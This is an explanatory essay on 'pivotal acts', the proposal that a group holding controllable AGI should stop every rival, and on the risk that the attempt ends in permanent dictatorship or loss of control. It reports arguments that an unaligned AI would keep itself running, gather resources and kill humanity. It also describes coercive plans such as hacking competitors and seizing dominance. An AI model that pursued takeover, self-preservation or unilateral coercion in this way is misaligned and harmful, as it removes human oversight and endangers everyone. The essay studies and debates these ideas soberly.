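# Pivotal acts and the risk of permanent bad outcomes from using advanced AI to seize control

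## Background: advanced AI, decisive control and irreversible outcomes

Several companies are trying to build AI that outperforms people at almost everything. Some researchers expect one of them to succeed and think a badly built system could kill everyone. They have argued that the first group with a controllable system should use it to stop all the others, which they call a pivotal act. Critics reply that a group able to stop every rival laboratory and government could also rule them, that AI could keep the group in power permanently, and that some permanent outcomes may be as bad as human extinction or worse.

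### AGI, superintelligence and alignment

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. *AGI*, a briefing by the Californian AI evaluation nonprofit METR, collects several more specific definitions. The earliest of these is from 1997, when Mark Gubrud, writing about nanotechnology and international security, described systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. METR itself uses the term for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, even on complicated projects that take months. Gubrud's definition is probably the most useful for a dispute about control, since an AI could meet OpenAI's definition and still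 be mediocre at planning a war.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person or organisation at nearly all intellectual work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where the idea of a pivotal act took shape, uses a stricter definition. Its *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* defines superintelligence as AI that can substantially surpass humanity as a whole in all strategically relevant activities, including economic, scientific and military ones. This is a much higher standard than beating every individual expert, because humanity also has armies, factories and billions of people who specialise. An AI that out-thinks the best physicists might still be unable to defeat an army.

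MIRI's researchers expect the step from AGI to superintelligence to be quick. *The Problem* points out that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that engineers can often enlarge an AI by connecting more processors, whereas the width of the birth canal limits the size of the human brain. It also cites the board game Go, in which AI went in about a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. But Go has fixed rules, and a program can easily practise against itself millions of times. Science and war offer much less opportunity for such practice. Go is therefore good evidence that AI can exceed human ability, but weaker evidence of how fast it would do so in other fields.

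Alignment means making an AI reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. MIRI divides the problem into outer alignment, which is picking a goal that stays acceptable when a very capable system pursues it to the limit, and inner alignment, which is getting any particular goal into the system at all. Developers currently train models by adjusting them until their behaviour looks right, and MIRI worries that good behaviour in training reveals little about what a far more capable system would pursue. Its research leadership puts the chance of extinction at upward of 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Other specialists give lower figures, though even one person's estimate can vary. MIRI quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as saying that he would tell governments 10% within 20 years, and in April 2024 that he actually thinks the risk is above 50%.

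Alignment does not determine whose intentions an AI carries out, so a perfectly aligned system would follow a dictator's orders as reliably as a doctor's. The case for stopping rivals therefore assumes a specific situation, in which one group has solved alignment well enough to use its AI for a very large task while others have not, or would use theirs for harm. Without any working alignment, no group would have a controllable AI to use. If every group could align its AI, the danger from rivals would be mostly misuse, and the argument that they might cause extinction by accident would be much weaker.

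### How a lead in AI might turn into power

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a general reason to expect intelligence to bring power. Gorillas are stronger than people, yet their fate now depends more on people than on gorillas. But the gap in intelligence between the two species is vast. An AI company some months ahead of another does not obviously have a comparable advantage, so the argument needs a mechanism that turns a small lead into a large one.

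AI that does AI research could be that mechanism. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) estimates that human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while the computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold and the cost of running a model of fixed ability falls about tenfold. Together, the last two trends mean that the "AI population" at a given level of ability can grow about 25-fold a year. At that rate, a company whose systems did the work of 1,000 researchers would have the equivalent of 25,000 a year later and 625,000 the year after. This calculation leaves out any improvement in the ability of each copy.

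Researchers at Forethought argue that AI would probably fit a century of technological progress into less than ten years. To illustrate, they imagine the twentieth century happening ten times faster. The first atomic test would come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. At that pace, a group six months ahead of its rivals would have a lead equivalent to five years of ordinary progress. For comparison, the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for about four years.

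Such a group might use its lead to develop new weapons. The Forethought researchers mention bioweapons, drone swarms and nanotechnology, and they list takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a danger separate from takeover by the AI itself. They expect mathematics and computer science to speed up most, and fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, to speed up much less. Most weapons probably belong with the slower fields because people still have to build and test them, though cyberattacks are an exception.

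AI already does some of the work of building AI. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said that by its own measure Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. In November METR, an outside organization that Anthropic had allowed to examine internal data and interview staff, estimated that the company was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributes roughly 80% of it to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Staff still used the models mainly as assistants. METR's index may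 overstate the gain because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and outsiders have to take more than usual on trust because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The feedback loop seems to have started, but a doubling at one company is still far from a tenfold acceleration of technology in general.

### Decisive strategic advantage and the singleton

Bostrom calls a sufficient lead a decisive strategic advantage, which he defines as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". It is unclear whether anyone has ever had one. The usual candidate is the American atomic monopoly after 1945, which readers of Bostrom's book debated in *Superintelligence 7*, in an online group led by Katja Grace (2014). One participant suggested that the United States could have bombed Soviet cities with its first few weapons, built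 more while the Soviet Union was off balance, and come to dominate the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a huge part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities might only have prompted it to overrun the rest of Europe. Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world this way, a small group inside the country would have found it very hard to do so. Her point applies directly to an AI company, since it is subject to a government.

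Size is a further obstacle. The group discussed a team with a billion-dollar budget, which would need something like a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano noted that even this gain would give the team only a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start seizing other people's. Another participant objected that the team need not match the whole economy, since superiority over the main armies might be enough. A project that started with a hundred billion dollars would need only a 100-fold gain to match the output of the billion-dollar team after a 10,000-fold gain.

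Christiano did agree with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how fast capability would change and how much warning others would have. If rivals and governments see the lead coming, they can catch up, bargain or send in the police. Their own research would also be accelerating, because they would have some of the same tools.

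A decisive strategic advantage is a capability that its holder can leave unused. If the holder uses it to keep everyone else from catching up, the result may be a singleton, which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

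A singleton could take very different forms. It could be a democratic world republic whose inhabitants elect their government and pursue goals as varied as those of people in a liberal state today. It could also be a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, even if the machine only guaranteed basic security and people hardly noticed it from day to day.

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, and he sees advantages in a good one. It could end arms races and, if created before anyone gained a decisive lead, keep a single state or elite from taking everything. His chief worry is that when a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. If one country has a ruinous government, its neighbours can overtake it, take in its emigrants, show its reformers that something better is possible, and sometimes invade it,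 but a singleton has no neighbours to do this. Bostrom adds that surveillance, mind control and other security technologies might make a singleton permanently stable, and that trying to create one by force while opponents still have significant power would carry serious risks.

### Permanent loss without extinction

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom divided such catastrophes into four classes, any of which could result from an attempt to seize control through AI.

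- Human extinction. The group's AI turns out not to be controllable after all.
- Permanent stagnation. People survive but never reach technological maturity, which is roughly the most productive and capable technology that is feasible. A regime that bans advanced AI and never lifts the ban could cause this with the best of intentions.
- Flawed realisation. Civilisation reaches technological maturity in a form that is dismally and irreparably defective, for instance because its rulers put it to worthless or cruel ends.
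- Subsequent ruination. Civilisation reaches maturity with good prospects and later destroys them. A benign ruling group might pass its powers to a much worse successor.

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He sorts these catastrophes by which aspects of the future get locked in, meaning that they become very likely to persist for an extremely long time. The result could be a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or what he calls an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation is intact "but locked into a terrible form, with little or no value".

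Under either scheme, a bad government can belong in the same category as extinction if nobody can ever remove it. A tyranny that lasts forty years may kill millions of people, but the survivors can still rebuild. Outcomes in the same category are not necessarily equally bad. Some permanent dystopias might contain many lives worth living. Others could be worse than an empty world if they contained far more suffering than has existed on Earth so far. Researchers call the risk of such suffering an s-risk.

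### The objection in four premises

The objection to pivotal acts rests on four premises. If all four are true, a pivotal act carries its own existential risk. It could still be the better choice, depending on how likely extinction is without it. Someone who accepts MIRI's estimate of more than 90% has much more reason to run a considerable risk of permanent tyranny than someone who thinks the probability is closer to 10%.

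1. Stopping all rivals requires dominance. The group would have to block every company and every state that could build a dangerous AI, nuclear powers included, against the will of those that object. Bostrom's barely noticeable machine suggests that such an agency might use its power for very little, but it would need the power all the same.

2. Dominance could become permanent. Past rulers grew old, faced foreign enemies and depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse to obey. A group whose AI did the policing and the fighting might escape most of these limits.

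3. The holders of that dominance may rule badly, or may lose control of the AI through which they rule. They could lose control without any sudden failure, simply by leaving more and more decisions to the system. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, a newsletter from December 2026, expects very strong pressure towards a handover of this kind once a superintelligence exists, even an aligned one.

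4. Some of the results would be as bad as extinction or worse. If this premise is false, defenders of a pivotal act have a simple reply, which is that people who survive under a bad government are better off than people who do not survive at all.

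## What a pivotal act is

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the MIRI researcher who coined the term, defined a pivotal act as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. He wrote this definition in *Pivotal act*, a 2015 article for Arbital, a site of explanatory articles that the discussion forum LessWrong now hosts. The definition doesn't mention rivals, governments or force, but people usually use the term more narrowly. The explainer *What are "pivotal acts"?* describes this narrower meaning as a unilateral action, taken with powerful AI, that is supposed to greatly reduce the danger from AI, often by delaying everyone else's work on it. People on both sides of the debate switch between the two meanings.

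### Why the term is "guarded"

Yudkowsky calls "pivotal act" a guarded term, meaning that people should be unusually strict about not stretching it. Suppose a funder worried about extinction offers grants for AI safety, but a researcher would rather write about self-driving trucks putting drivers out of work. The researcher could argue that unemployment slows growth, which makes countries more hostile to each other and so more likely to race to build AI. Even if each step is true, growth and international goodwill have thousands of other causes, so the research would barely change humanity's chances. Arbital describes this as bait and switch, since the applicant cites extinction to get the money and then spends it on an easier problem.

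Until November 2021, the word "pivotal" also covered catastrophes. An AI that killed everyone was a pivotal event because it would settle the long-run future as firmly as a rescue would. This made it hard to ask, for example, how difficult the easiest pivotal act would be, since destroying the world qualified and is probably much easier than saving it. With Yudkowsky's agreement, an editor changed the page so that pivotal acts are good by definition. Their bad counterparts are called existential catastrophes, and "astronomically significant events" covers both.

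Under the new definition, a group that stops every rival AI project and then rules the world badly forever has caused an existential catastrophe rather than performed a pivotal act. Because the group could not have known this for certain beforehand, nobody can defend a plan by pointing out that pivotal acts are good. The dispute is therefore about *attempting* a pivotal act.

### Cases that pass and cases that fail

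Nobody can check what will matter in a billion years, so Arbital offers a rougher but still strict test. A pivotal act "upsets the gameboard", meaning it either secures a win for humanity or drastically raises the probability of one.

**A theorem-proving oracle would not enable a pivotal act.** A powerful AI could be sealed off so thoroughly that it can only prove theorems people have chosen in advance, within Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics. A separate program checks each proof and throws it away, so the operators learn only that the theorem is provable. This is about as safe as a superhuman AI could be, but nobody knows of a theorem whose provability would save the world. Other laboratories would carry on as before. The oracle might advance mathematics in ways that help with alignment, but that would be one contribution among many. The test is what people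 could do with a system, however impressive it is, so Arbital allows that the verdict could change if somebody thinks of a spectacularly clever use for the oracle.

**Uploading fifty researchers is a pivotal act.** An AI builds a device that scans human brains and runs them as software. Its operators upload fifty researchers and run them 10,000 times faster than normal, so that a century of thought takes less than four days. The researchers might still fail to solve alignment, but the act qualifies because it changes what determines their success. They would no longer be racing the rest of the world at equal speed, and would have almost unlimited time to check their work. They would also be the only uploads in existence, whereas the oracle would add to a large existing body of mathematics.

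**A mass failure of robotic cars** does not count as an existential catastrophe. In this example, the cars malfunction simultaneously and deliberately run people over. People die, but humanity recovers, and AI development is in roughly the same position as before. This verdict seems less secure than the others, because a disaster on that scale might well lead governments to halt AI research. By Arbital's reasoning, though, the halt would then be the significant event, and the accident would be one of several causes.

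A deck of cards illustrates how large a change must be to count as pivotal. The aces are superintelligences, good if red and disastrous if black, and dealing continues until an ace turns up or some other card stops the game. Chess programs and voice assistants are ordinary cards, since building them does not prevent anyone from building a superintelligence later. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal. One that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal. A joker that permanently prevents any ace from appearing would be astronomically significant but not necessarily good, since it could bring about what Bostrom calls permanent stagnation.

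With a world population of about eight billion, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation. That is an enormous achievement, but it isn't pivotal, because an event is pivotal only if the best strategy after it would be very different. Arbital gives no threshold between one percentage point and eighty, and reasonable people could disagree about whether a card that added fifteen would be pivotal.

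Arbital also says that curing cancer, proving the Riemann hypothesis or making a billion dollars on the stock market would not be pivotal acts, while making some people significantly smarter than anyone alive today could be. It lists a world government with a powerful system for monitoring dangerous technologies as only borderline, even though this might be the largest political change in history. The page gives no reason, but a plausible one is that monitoring limits the danger without removing it.

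### "Burn all GPUs"

Yudkowsky's best-known example is "burn all GPUs", the processors that companies use to train and run AI. In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, he writes that he does not advocate this. He calls it a "mild overestimate" of the power needed to stop others from destroying the world six months or three years later.

Yudkowsky uses the example to test proposals for keeping an AI safe, asking whether the method would work on a system capable of shutting down every GPU in the world. He thinks many clever proposals fail this test, either because the system could not do anything so powerful or because the method would not keep it under control if it could. Arbital illustrates the first kind of failure with a rock that has "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it, which is perfectly safe but useless.

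Yudkowsky has given two reasons for choosing an example as alarming as "burn all GPUs". The first is that all known pivotal acts lie outside the Overton window, the range of policies that people can respectably discuss, so he picked one that he could truthfully disown when someone objected. He has said that the act he would actually prefer is also outside that range, without naming it. He gave the second reason in a comment on a proposal by the AI researcher Andrew Critch. Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* had suggested a worldwide security system that would physically shut down equipment running rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked who would run it, what violence they would use against countries that refused monitoring, and whether the resulting dictatorship would stay friendly to its citizens. He wrote that he had used the GPU example "to be frank about these things being scary".

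These reasons do not fit together perfectly. The example makes clear how much power a pivotal act might take, and Yudkowsky's questions to Critch are worth asking about any milder-sounding plan. But because its author disowns the example, readers cannot use it to judge the act he favours, which could be much gentler or much worse. The example also makes destroying other people's property seem essential to a pivotal act, which it is not.

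### Task-directed and sovereign AI

The choice of AI matters as much as the choice of act. A task-directed AGI, which Bostrom calls a genie, carries out a series of human orders that each take a bounded amount of effort and resources. "Cure this patient's cancer" is a bounded order, whereas "make the world as healthy as possible" can always absorb more effort. A sovereign AI pursues long-term goals on its own judgement and, according to Arbital's *Strategic AGI typology*, should neither require nor accept further direction.

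*Task AGI*, another Arbital page, gives several reasons why the bounded kind may be easier to make safe:

- It can ask its users what they meant, before and during the task, provided it notices that an order is ambiguous.
- It needs only enough ability for the task, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could.
- Its work comes to an end, within some limited region and time.
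- Its developers must describe a safe way of doing one thing, which is probably simpler than describing everything that people value.

Even so, the page says only that this might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". At least one critic doubts the comparison, because an instruction to find out what a person wants may be a fairly natural concept for a machine, whereas an apparently simple physical task carries countless unstated conditions about what not to damage.

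The drawback of a task-directed AGI is moral hazard. Its users face the temptation to misuse it for as long as they have it, because they can always give another order. If it can stop every rival laboratory this month, it can probably silence the operators' political opponents next month. With a sovereign, the builders face that temptation mainly during development, when they may not yet have any special power. A task-directed AGI may be the design least likely to escape human control, but it also leaves the most power with a few humans.

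### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky once proposed a goal for a sovereign AI that would avoid giving its builders this power. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would do what he asked but disappoint him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

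The proposal extends this to everyone. The AI would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. In another example, Fred decides to kill Steve. Fred claims he wants to stop Steve from hurting people, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. An extrapolation of the person Fred wishes he were would leave out the murder.

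People's extrapolated wishes would still conflict, so the AI would act where they cohere. Coherence depends on the strength and clarity of preferences as well as the number of people who hold them, so a firm preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need much more agreement before steering the world into a specific future than before ruling one out. If people's wishes turned out too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

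He intended this as an "initial dynamic", a first step that might produce a constitution, a legislative procedure or an entirely different AI, and not as a permanent system of government. He wanted to avoid hijacking humanity's destiny. He wrote that the programmers were "ordinary shmucks" who had no claim to a larger vote than anyone else, and that their morality might look barbaric to later generations. He has also given the example of the ancient Greeks, who might have programmed a superintelligence to fill the future with glorious deaths in combat.

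The programmers would still have some influence because they would have to define the starting procedure, and Yudkowsky conceded that different starting definitions might lead to different final results. They would also have to decide whether to look at the outcome before letting the AI act on it. Looking would let them reject a result because they dislike it, but if nobody looks, an uncaught mistake in the code might kill everyone.

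Yudkowsky came to think that coherent extrapolated volition was far too difficult for anyone's first AGI, and he now proposes it as a second step. First, a task-directed AGI would perform a relatively simple pivotal act, so that people could work on the harder project without the threat of immediate extinction. He hoped everyone involved could agree on the second step in advance and set up ways to hold the project to it. But between the steps, the operators would have an AI able to overpower everyone else, and it is hard to see who could make them keep the agreement.

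### Coups, strikes, treaties and commercial leads

Critics often describe a pivotal act as a coup or an act of war, and some proposed acts would be. To separate these ideas, it helps to ask whether one actor carries out the act alone, whether it forces others to comply, and whether the actor's control lasts.

| Action | Unilateral? | Coercive? | Lasting control? | Could it be pivotal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
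| Coup | Usually | Yes | That is normally the aim | Only if it greatly improves humanity's long-run prospects |
| Preventive strike | Often | Yes | No | Only if the delay is long enough for someone to remove the danger |
| Treaty halting AI | No | Towards violators, and perhaps non-members | Shared, while the treaty holds | Yes, if it holds or people use the time well |
| Commercial lead | Yes | No | Rarely | Not by itself |
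| Greatly enhancing human intelligence | Not necessarily | No, if people volunteer | No | Yes, on Arbital's list |

A coup changes who governs, but most coups in history made little difference to humanity's long-run prospects. A preventive strike destroys a capability that an opponent could rebuild. Even a strike on all the world's chip factories might be only borderline pivotal by Arbital's standard, since it would postpone AGI without making it safer. A treaty could qualify, because the definition doesn't require a pivotal act to be unilateral. A commercial lead, like a billion dollars made on the stock market, is not pivotal in itself. The company could use its lead to carry out a pivotal act, or lose it to a competitor.

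Intelligence enhancement shows that the definition requires none of the three features. Many clinics in many countries could offer it to volunteers, and nobody would need to be in charge afterwards. Its effects would have to last, because otherwise it would make no difference in a billion years, but they could last without a permanent ruler. Arbital also lists preventing all hostile superintelligences, and says that in the nice case this would be only temporary and cause acceptable collateral damage. Mayer (2023), in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, complains that many people take the term to mean a dystopian plan to take over the world with AGI. His counterexample is an act that makes machine-learning researchers omniscient and involves no monolithic control structure. It would presumably be pivotal because researchers who fully understood the danger would not create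 it.

The correction is fair, but it helps defenders of pivotal acts less than it might seem. The gentler examples change what some people know or how well they think, which does not stop a reckless laboratory elsewhere. Fifty uploaded researchers with a perfect solution to alignment would still have to persuade every other developer to use it, or stop the others from going ahead. One of Critch's commenters, who favoured uploading as a less destructive alternative to melting GPUs, wanted the uploads to monitor AGI projects around the world and intervene before anything dangerous happened, which is a form of policing. A pivotal act need not be coercive, but one that reliably stops every unwilling rival almost certainly is, and the objection from dominance applies to such acts.

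### The dispute over the term

People have never consistently used "pivotal act" in its strict sense. In June 2022 Raymond Arnold, who writes on LessWrong as Raemon, published *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*. He wanted people to stop using the term for anything that delayed AGI by a few years or decades. He thought most people had picked it up from context after MIRI published a series of conversations in 2021, without reading the definition.

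A commenter pointed out that a delay can be pivotal if it comes with a plan for using the time. For example, a six-year delay would be enough if some other project would secure a good future provided that humanity survived for six years after the first AGI. Another participant replied that the people who used the looser meaning definitely had no such plan, and that when he raised this with them in person, they seemed not to have realised they needed one. Arnold's complaint was therefore about more than vocabulary, since the looser meaning lets people treat a delay as if it were enough to secure a good future.

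Another reader objected to the idea of a guarded term. The Arbital page describes what "AI alignment researchers" mean by its vocabulary, and this reader suspected that the phrase referred to about half a dozen people talking in MIRI's office. The objection has some merit, because a small group can define a term however it likes but cannot expect strangers to know that the term is guarded, particularly when "pivotal" and "act" already have ordinary meanings.

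The most substantial reply, apparently by the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit, recommended dropping the term altogether. Kulveit argued that it draws an artificial line through a continuous range of actions and nudges people towards heroic ones. He thought complex systems mostly become safer through other kinds of intervention, and he expected the same of AI. Engineers make a nuclear power station safe by intervening at many points and adding layers of defence, so that one failure does not cause the next. Kulveit granted that an armed team could also have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and safely stopping the plant.

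A defender of the concept answered that nobody can tell from general rules about complex systems whether AGI is an exception, and that people who relied on those rules would die if it were. Kulveit replied that commercial incentives might contribute much to making AI safe, because developers may find that aligned systems perform better as systems become more powerful. Many such pressures could steer the world towards safety without any event that looked important at the time. He did not claim that this would be enough.

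In the deck of cards analogy, eighty cards that each add one percentage point would do as much as Arbital's pivotal card, so small improvements can replace a pivotal act if enough of them exist and their effects add up. The nuclear analogy may exaggerate how easily they add up, because the operator of a power station controls all its layers of defence, whereas careful work at ten AI companies does not protect anyone from an eleventh that skips it, unless regulators or competitors can restrain that company. One participant in the exchange defended the concept on roughly these grounds, arguing that many vaguely helpful plans would not get humanity out of danger even if people carried out all of them. Kulveit agreed that it was worth asking where any plan is supposed to reach a safe ending, but he rejected the assumption that many small changes generally do not add up to a safe ending.

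## The case for one decisive act and the objections to each step

Yudkowsky made his case for a pivotal act mainly in *AGI Ruin* and in an online conversation from September 2021, in which Ngo and Yudkowsky debated how hard alignment is. (Richard Ngo is an AI researcher who is more hopeful about it.) Yudkowsky did not set the argument out formally, but it has roughly this structure:

1. An AGI that nobody has aligned will kill everyone once it is powerful enough.
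2. Other groups will build AGI within months or a few years of the first one, and at least one of them will fail to align it.
3. No AI weak enough to be safe could stop them.
4. No government or wider coalition will stop them in time.
5. So the first group with an AGI it can control must use it to stop them.

The conclusion also assumes that the group can carry out the act without killing everyone. Yudkowsky doubts this. He wrote in 2022 that he would accept a powerful AGI that performed some pivotal feat of engineering with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people, and that the methods of the time were not on course to achieve even that. He is describing what survival would take, and he doesn't expect any existing company to manage it.

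Someone who gives each of the four premises an 80% chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should give only a 41% chance that all four are true. The premises are probably not independent, though. For example, if rivals are only three months behind, governments also have less time to react.

### Would an unaligned AGI kill everyone, and how soon would rivals build one?

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, has given the most explicit defence of the claim that unaligned AGI is deadly. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (Bensinger, 2023) considers an AI that can reason about the hard sciences about as well as people do. Bensinger expects such a system to steer towards particular outcomes, because difficult scientific work seems to require this. Whatever the outcome, the AI will usually be more likely to achieve it if it stays switched on,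 gains resources and removes anyone who might interfere. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Unless the AI values human survival for its own sake, Bensinger thinks it will kill everyone once it has an easy and reliable way to do so. He thinks this would very likely happen within five years of a developer knowing how to build such a system, and possibly within months.

Ngo questioned whether intelligence has to come with goals of this kind. Evolution shaped people to survive and compete, whereas developers could train an AI mostly to make predictions or prove theorems. It might then understand the world better than people do without trying to change it. He cited GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which could do some reasoning but showed little sign of pursuing goals. Yudkowsky replied that the underlying skills overlap too much. Training a system to drive red cars well also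 gives it the ability to drive blue ones, and he thought that proving theorems has more in common with manipulating people than it appears to. He granted that an AI with the general ability of a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level.

Ngo may well be right that an AI system can be both very intelligent and harmless, but the premise still holds if even one developer builds one that isn't harmless. Developers have strong reasons to do so, since an AI that can run a project by itself is presumably worth more than one that only answers questions. Anthropic's claims about how much of its research Claude leads suggest that the industry has moved toward AI that can run projects by itself.

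Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepts that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and permanently disempowering humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. But he objects to the idea of a single failure in a world otherwise like today's. He expects that before any AI can overpower everyone with nanotechnology, other systems will have either killed people in more boring ways or radically advanced human research. Researchers could also learn a lot from experiments on these weaker systems. If he is right, later groups would build their AGIs in a much better-prepared world, and building them wouldn't by itself determine the outcome.

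Yudkowsky guessed in 2021 that the period in which very few actors have AGI would last, at best, between three months and two years. Computer chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so weaker and weaker groups become able to build what only the leader could build before. He thinks that every major power holding back would only postpone the problem, unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide.

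In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argues that people hold back from valuable technologies all the time. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Most countries barely pursue human cloning or the genetic modification of people, and they have not needed an explicit agreement to hold back. Sometimes progress is slow even when nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace also suspects that people who worry about AI treat any economic pressure as unlimited, and so dismiss any delay that cannot last forever.

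Her examples show that a gap of two years isn't inevitable. They are weaker evidence that a gap could last for decades, because no country expected to lose a war by falling behind in strep A vaccines, and one scientist editing babies' genes does not end the world. But five extra years could still matter a great deal, because the case for one decisive act depends on having no time for anything else.

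### Could a weaker AI stop them?

Yudkowsky argues that no weak AI could stop every rival. If the task took no more ability than people already have, they could do it now, and evidently they can't. An AI able to do it would be dangerous if the task takes far more ability than that. His example of a weak AI is one that improves public debate by posting scientifically literate arguments on Twitter, which would be safe but would not prevent a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

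The dilemma leaves out systems that are no cleverer than people but much more numerous. On Forethought's figures, a company could have the equivalent of 625,000 researchers within two years. An organisation of that size could do many things that nobody can do today, even if none of its members were superhuman. It would still be dangerous if its members were hostile, but people know more about supervising a large workforce than about supervising a superintelligence.

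Ngo suggested that the pivotal act could be to use AI to make progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky replied that this would require a better-aligned AI than other acts would, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. If someone has to run a superintelligence, he would rather it thought only about engineering nanosystems. Ngo saw alignment research as solving intellectual problems, which seemed less dangerous to him than acting on the world. Yudkowsky answered that every output of an AI acts on the world, whatever the programmers call it. He could imagine a narrow exception in which aliens offered an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a hard problem in number theory. An AI that had memorised a huge number of shallow patterns might then save the world without thinking deeply.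 He did not believe that alignment research is like this.

Christiano expects AI to be useful for alignment well before it is catastrophically dangerous. Systems can propose ideas, notice problems with them and suggest changes. He thinks that by the time they can double the pace of AI research, they could greatly speed up alignment too. He also rejects Yudkowsky's claim that people could not check the results, because in almost every field checking a solution is much easier than finding one. He concedes that the problem remains, since AI might fail at alignment for the same reasons people do.

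Christiano's condition may be nearly met, if METR's estimate for Anthropic is right. But that estimate is based on tasks that are easy to verify, and many tasks in alignment research are not. A proof can be checked step by step, while a flawed safety method may look fine until somebody uses it on a system too powerful to correct. AI could plausibly speed up AI development much more than the work of making AI safe.

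### Would anyone else act in time?

Andrew Critch's *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) makes the most direct case against the idea that the first developer must act alone. Critch agrees that AGI could cause extinction and that, if the world lets every project continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. But he denies that the first group with a safe AGI should therefore destroy everyone else's hardware. He argues that a company developing AGI will probably develop other surprising capabilities first. It can demonstrate these to neutral, influential outsiders who had not believed in them, and who can then help regulate the field. Critch thinks the usual argument wrongly assumes that technologists must do everything themselves, by force and at the last minute.

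One commenter replied that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. The commenter argued that people who talk about pivotal acts picture a world in which most other organisations do not care about the danger, so telling these people that shutting down AI is a job for the United Nations doesn't help unless they can persuade the United Nations. The commenter then noticed that Critch had addressed this, and added that Critch's opponents were much more pessimistic about whether evidence would move global institutions, and were not committing a fallacy.

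That seems right, and it makes the dispute a factual one about how institutions respond. In 2019 Christiano gave humanity even odds of rising to a challenge like this, and the response to COVID made him less confident. He also accepts that a ban on powerful AI would need a kind of international coordination that has often failed even when the stakes were obvious. On the other hand, another of Critch's commenters pointed out that a shock can change politicians' priorities without making them smarter. If, before COVID, someone had already met everyone at the FDA and had vaccine factories built and emergency trials designed, rapid approval would have been much easier to get. A developer that wanted outside help would likewise have to start preparing years before it had anything frightening to demonstrate.

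Christiano also makes a comparison that seems more damaging to Yudkowsky. An effective policy to restrict dangerous AI would be an unusual success by historical standards, but Christiano thinks it is considerably more likely to work than Yudkowsky's route, which requires a developer to solve alignment under time pressure, acquire overwhelming force and get away with using it. Yudkowsky himself puts the chance of survival very low. Grace similarly complains about people who were willing to design a godlike machine of perfect goodness but considered it delusional to try to coordinate a large number of human beings.

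Coordination does not require a world government. Grace gives the example of the whole world cooperating in not eating sand, because practically everybody knows it's a bad idea. If every developer saw unaligned AGI the same way, nobody would have to force them to stop. But developers disagree about the danger, and those who see the least danger are the most likely to continue.

### The harm done by the intention

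Critch thinks planning a pivotal act does damage long before anyone attempts it. Besides melting chips, the plans he has in mind include hacking into competitors' computers to destroy their data, running media campaigns to get them shut down by legal means, and demonstrating a powerful weapon and then telling them to stop "or else".

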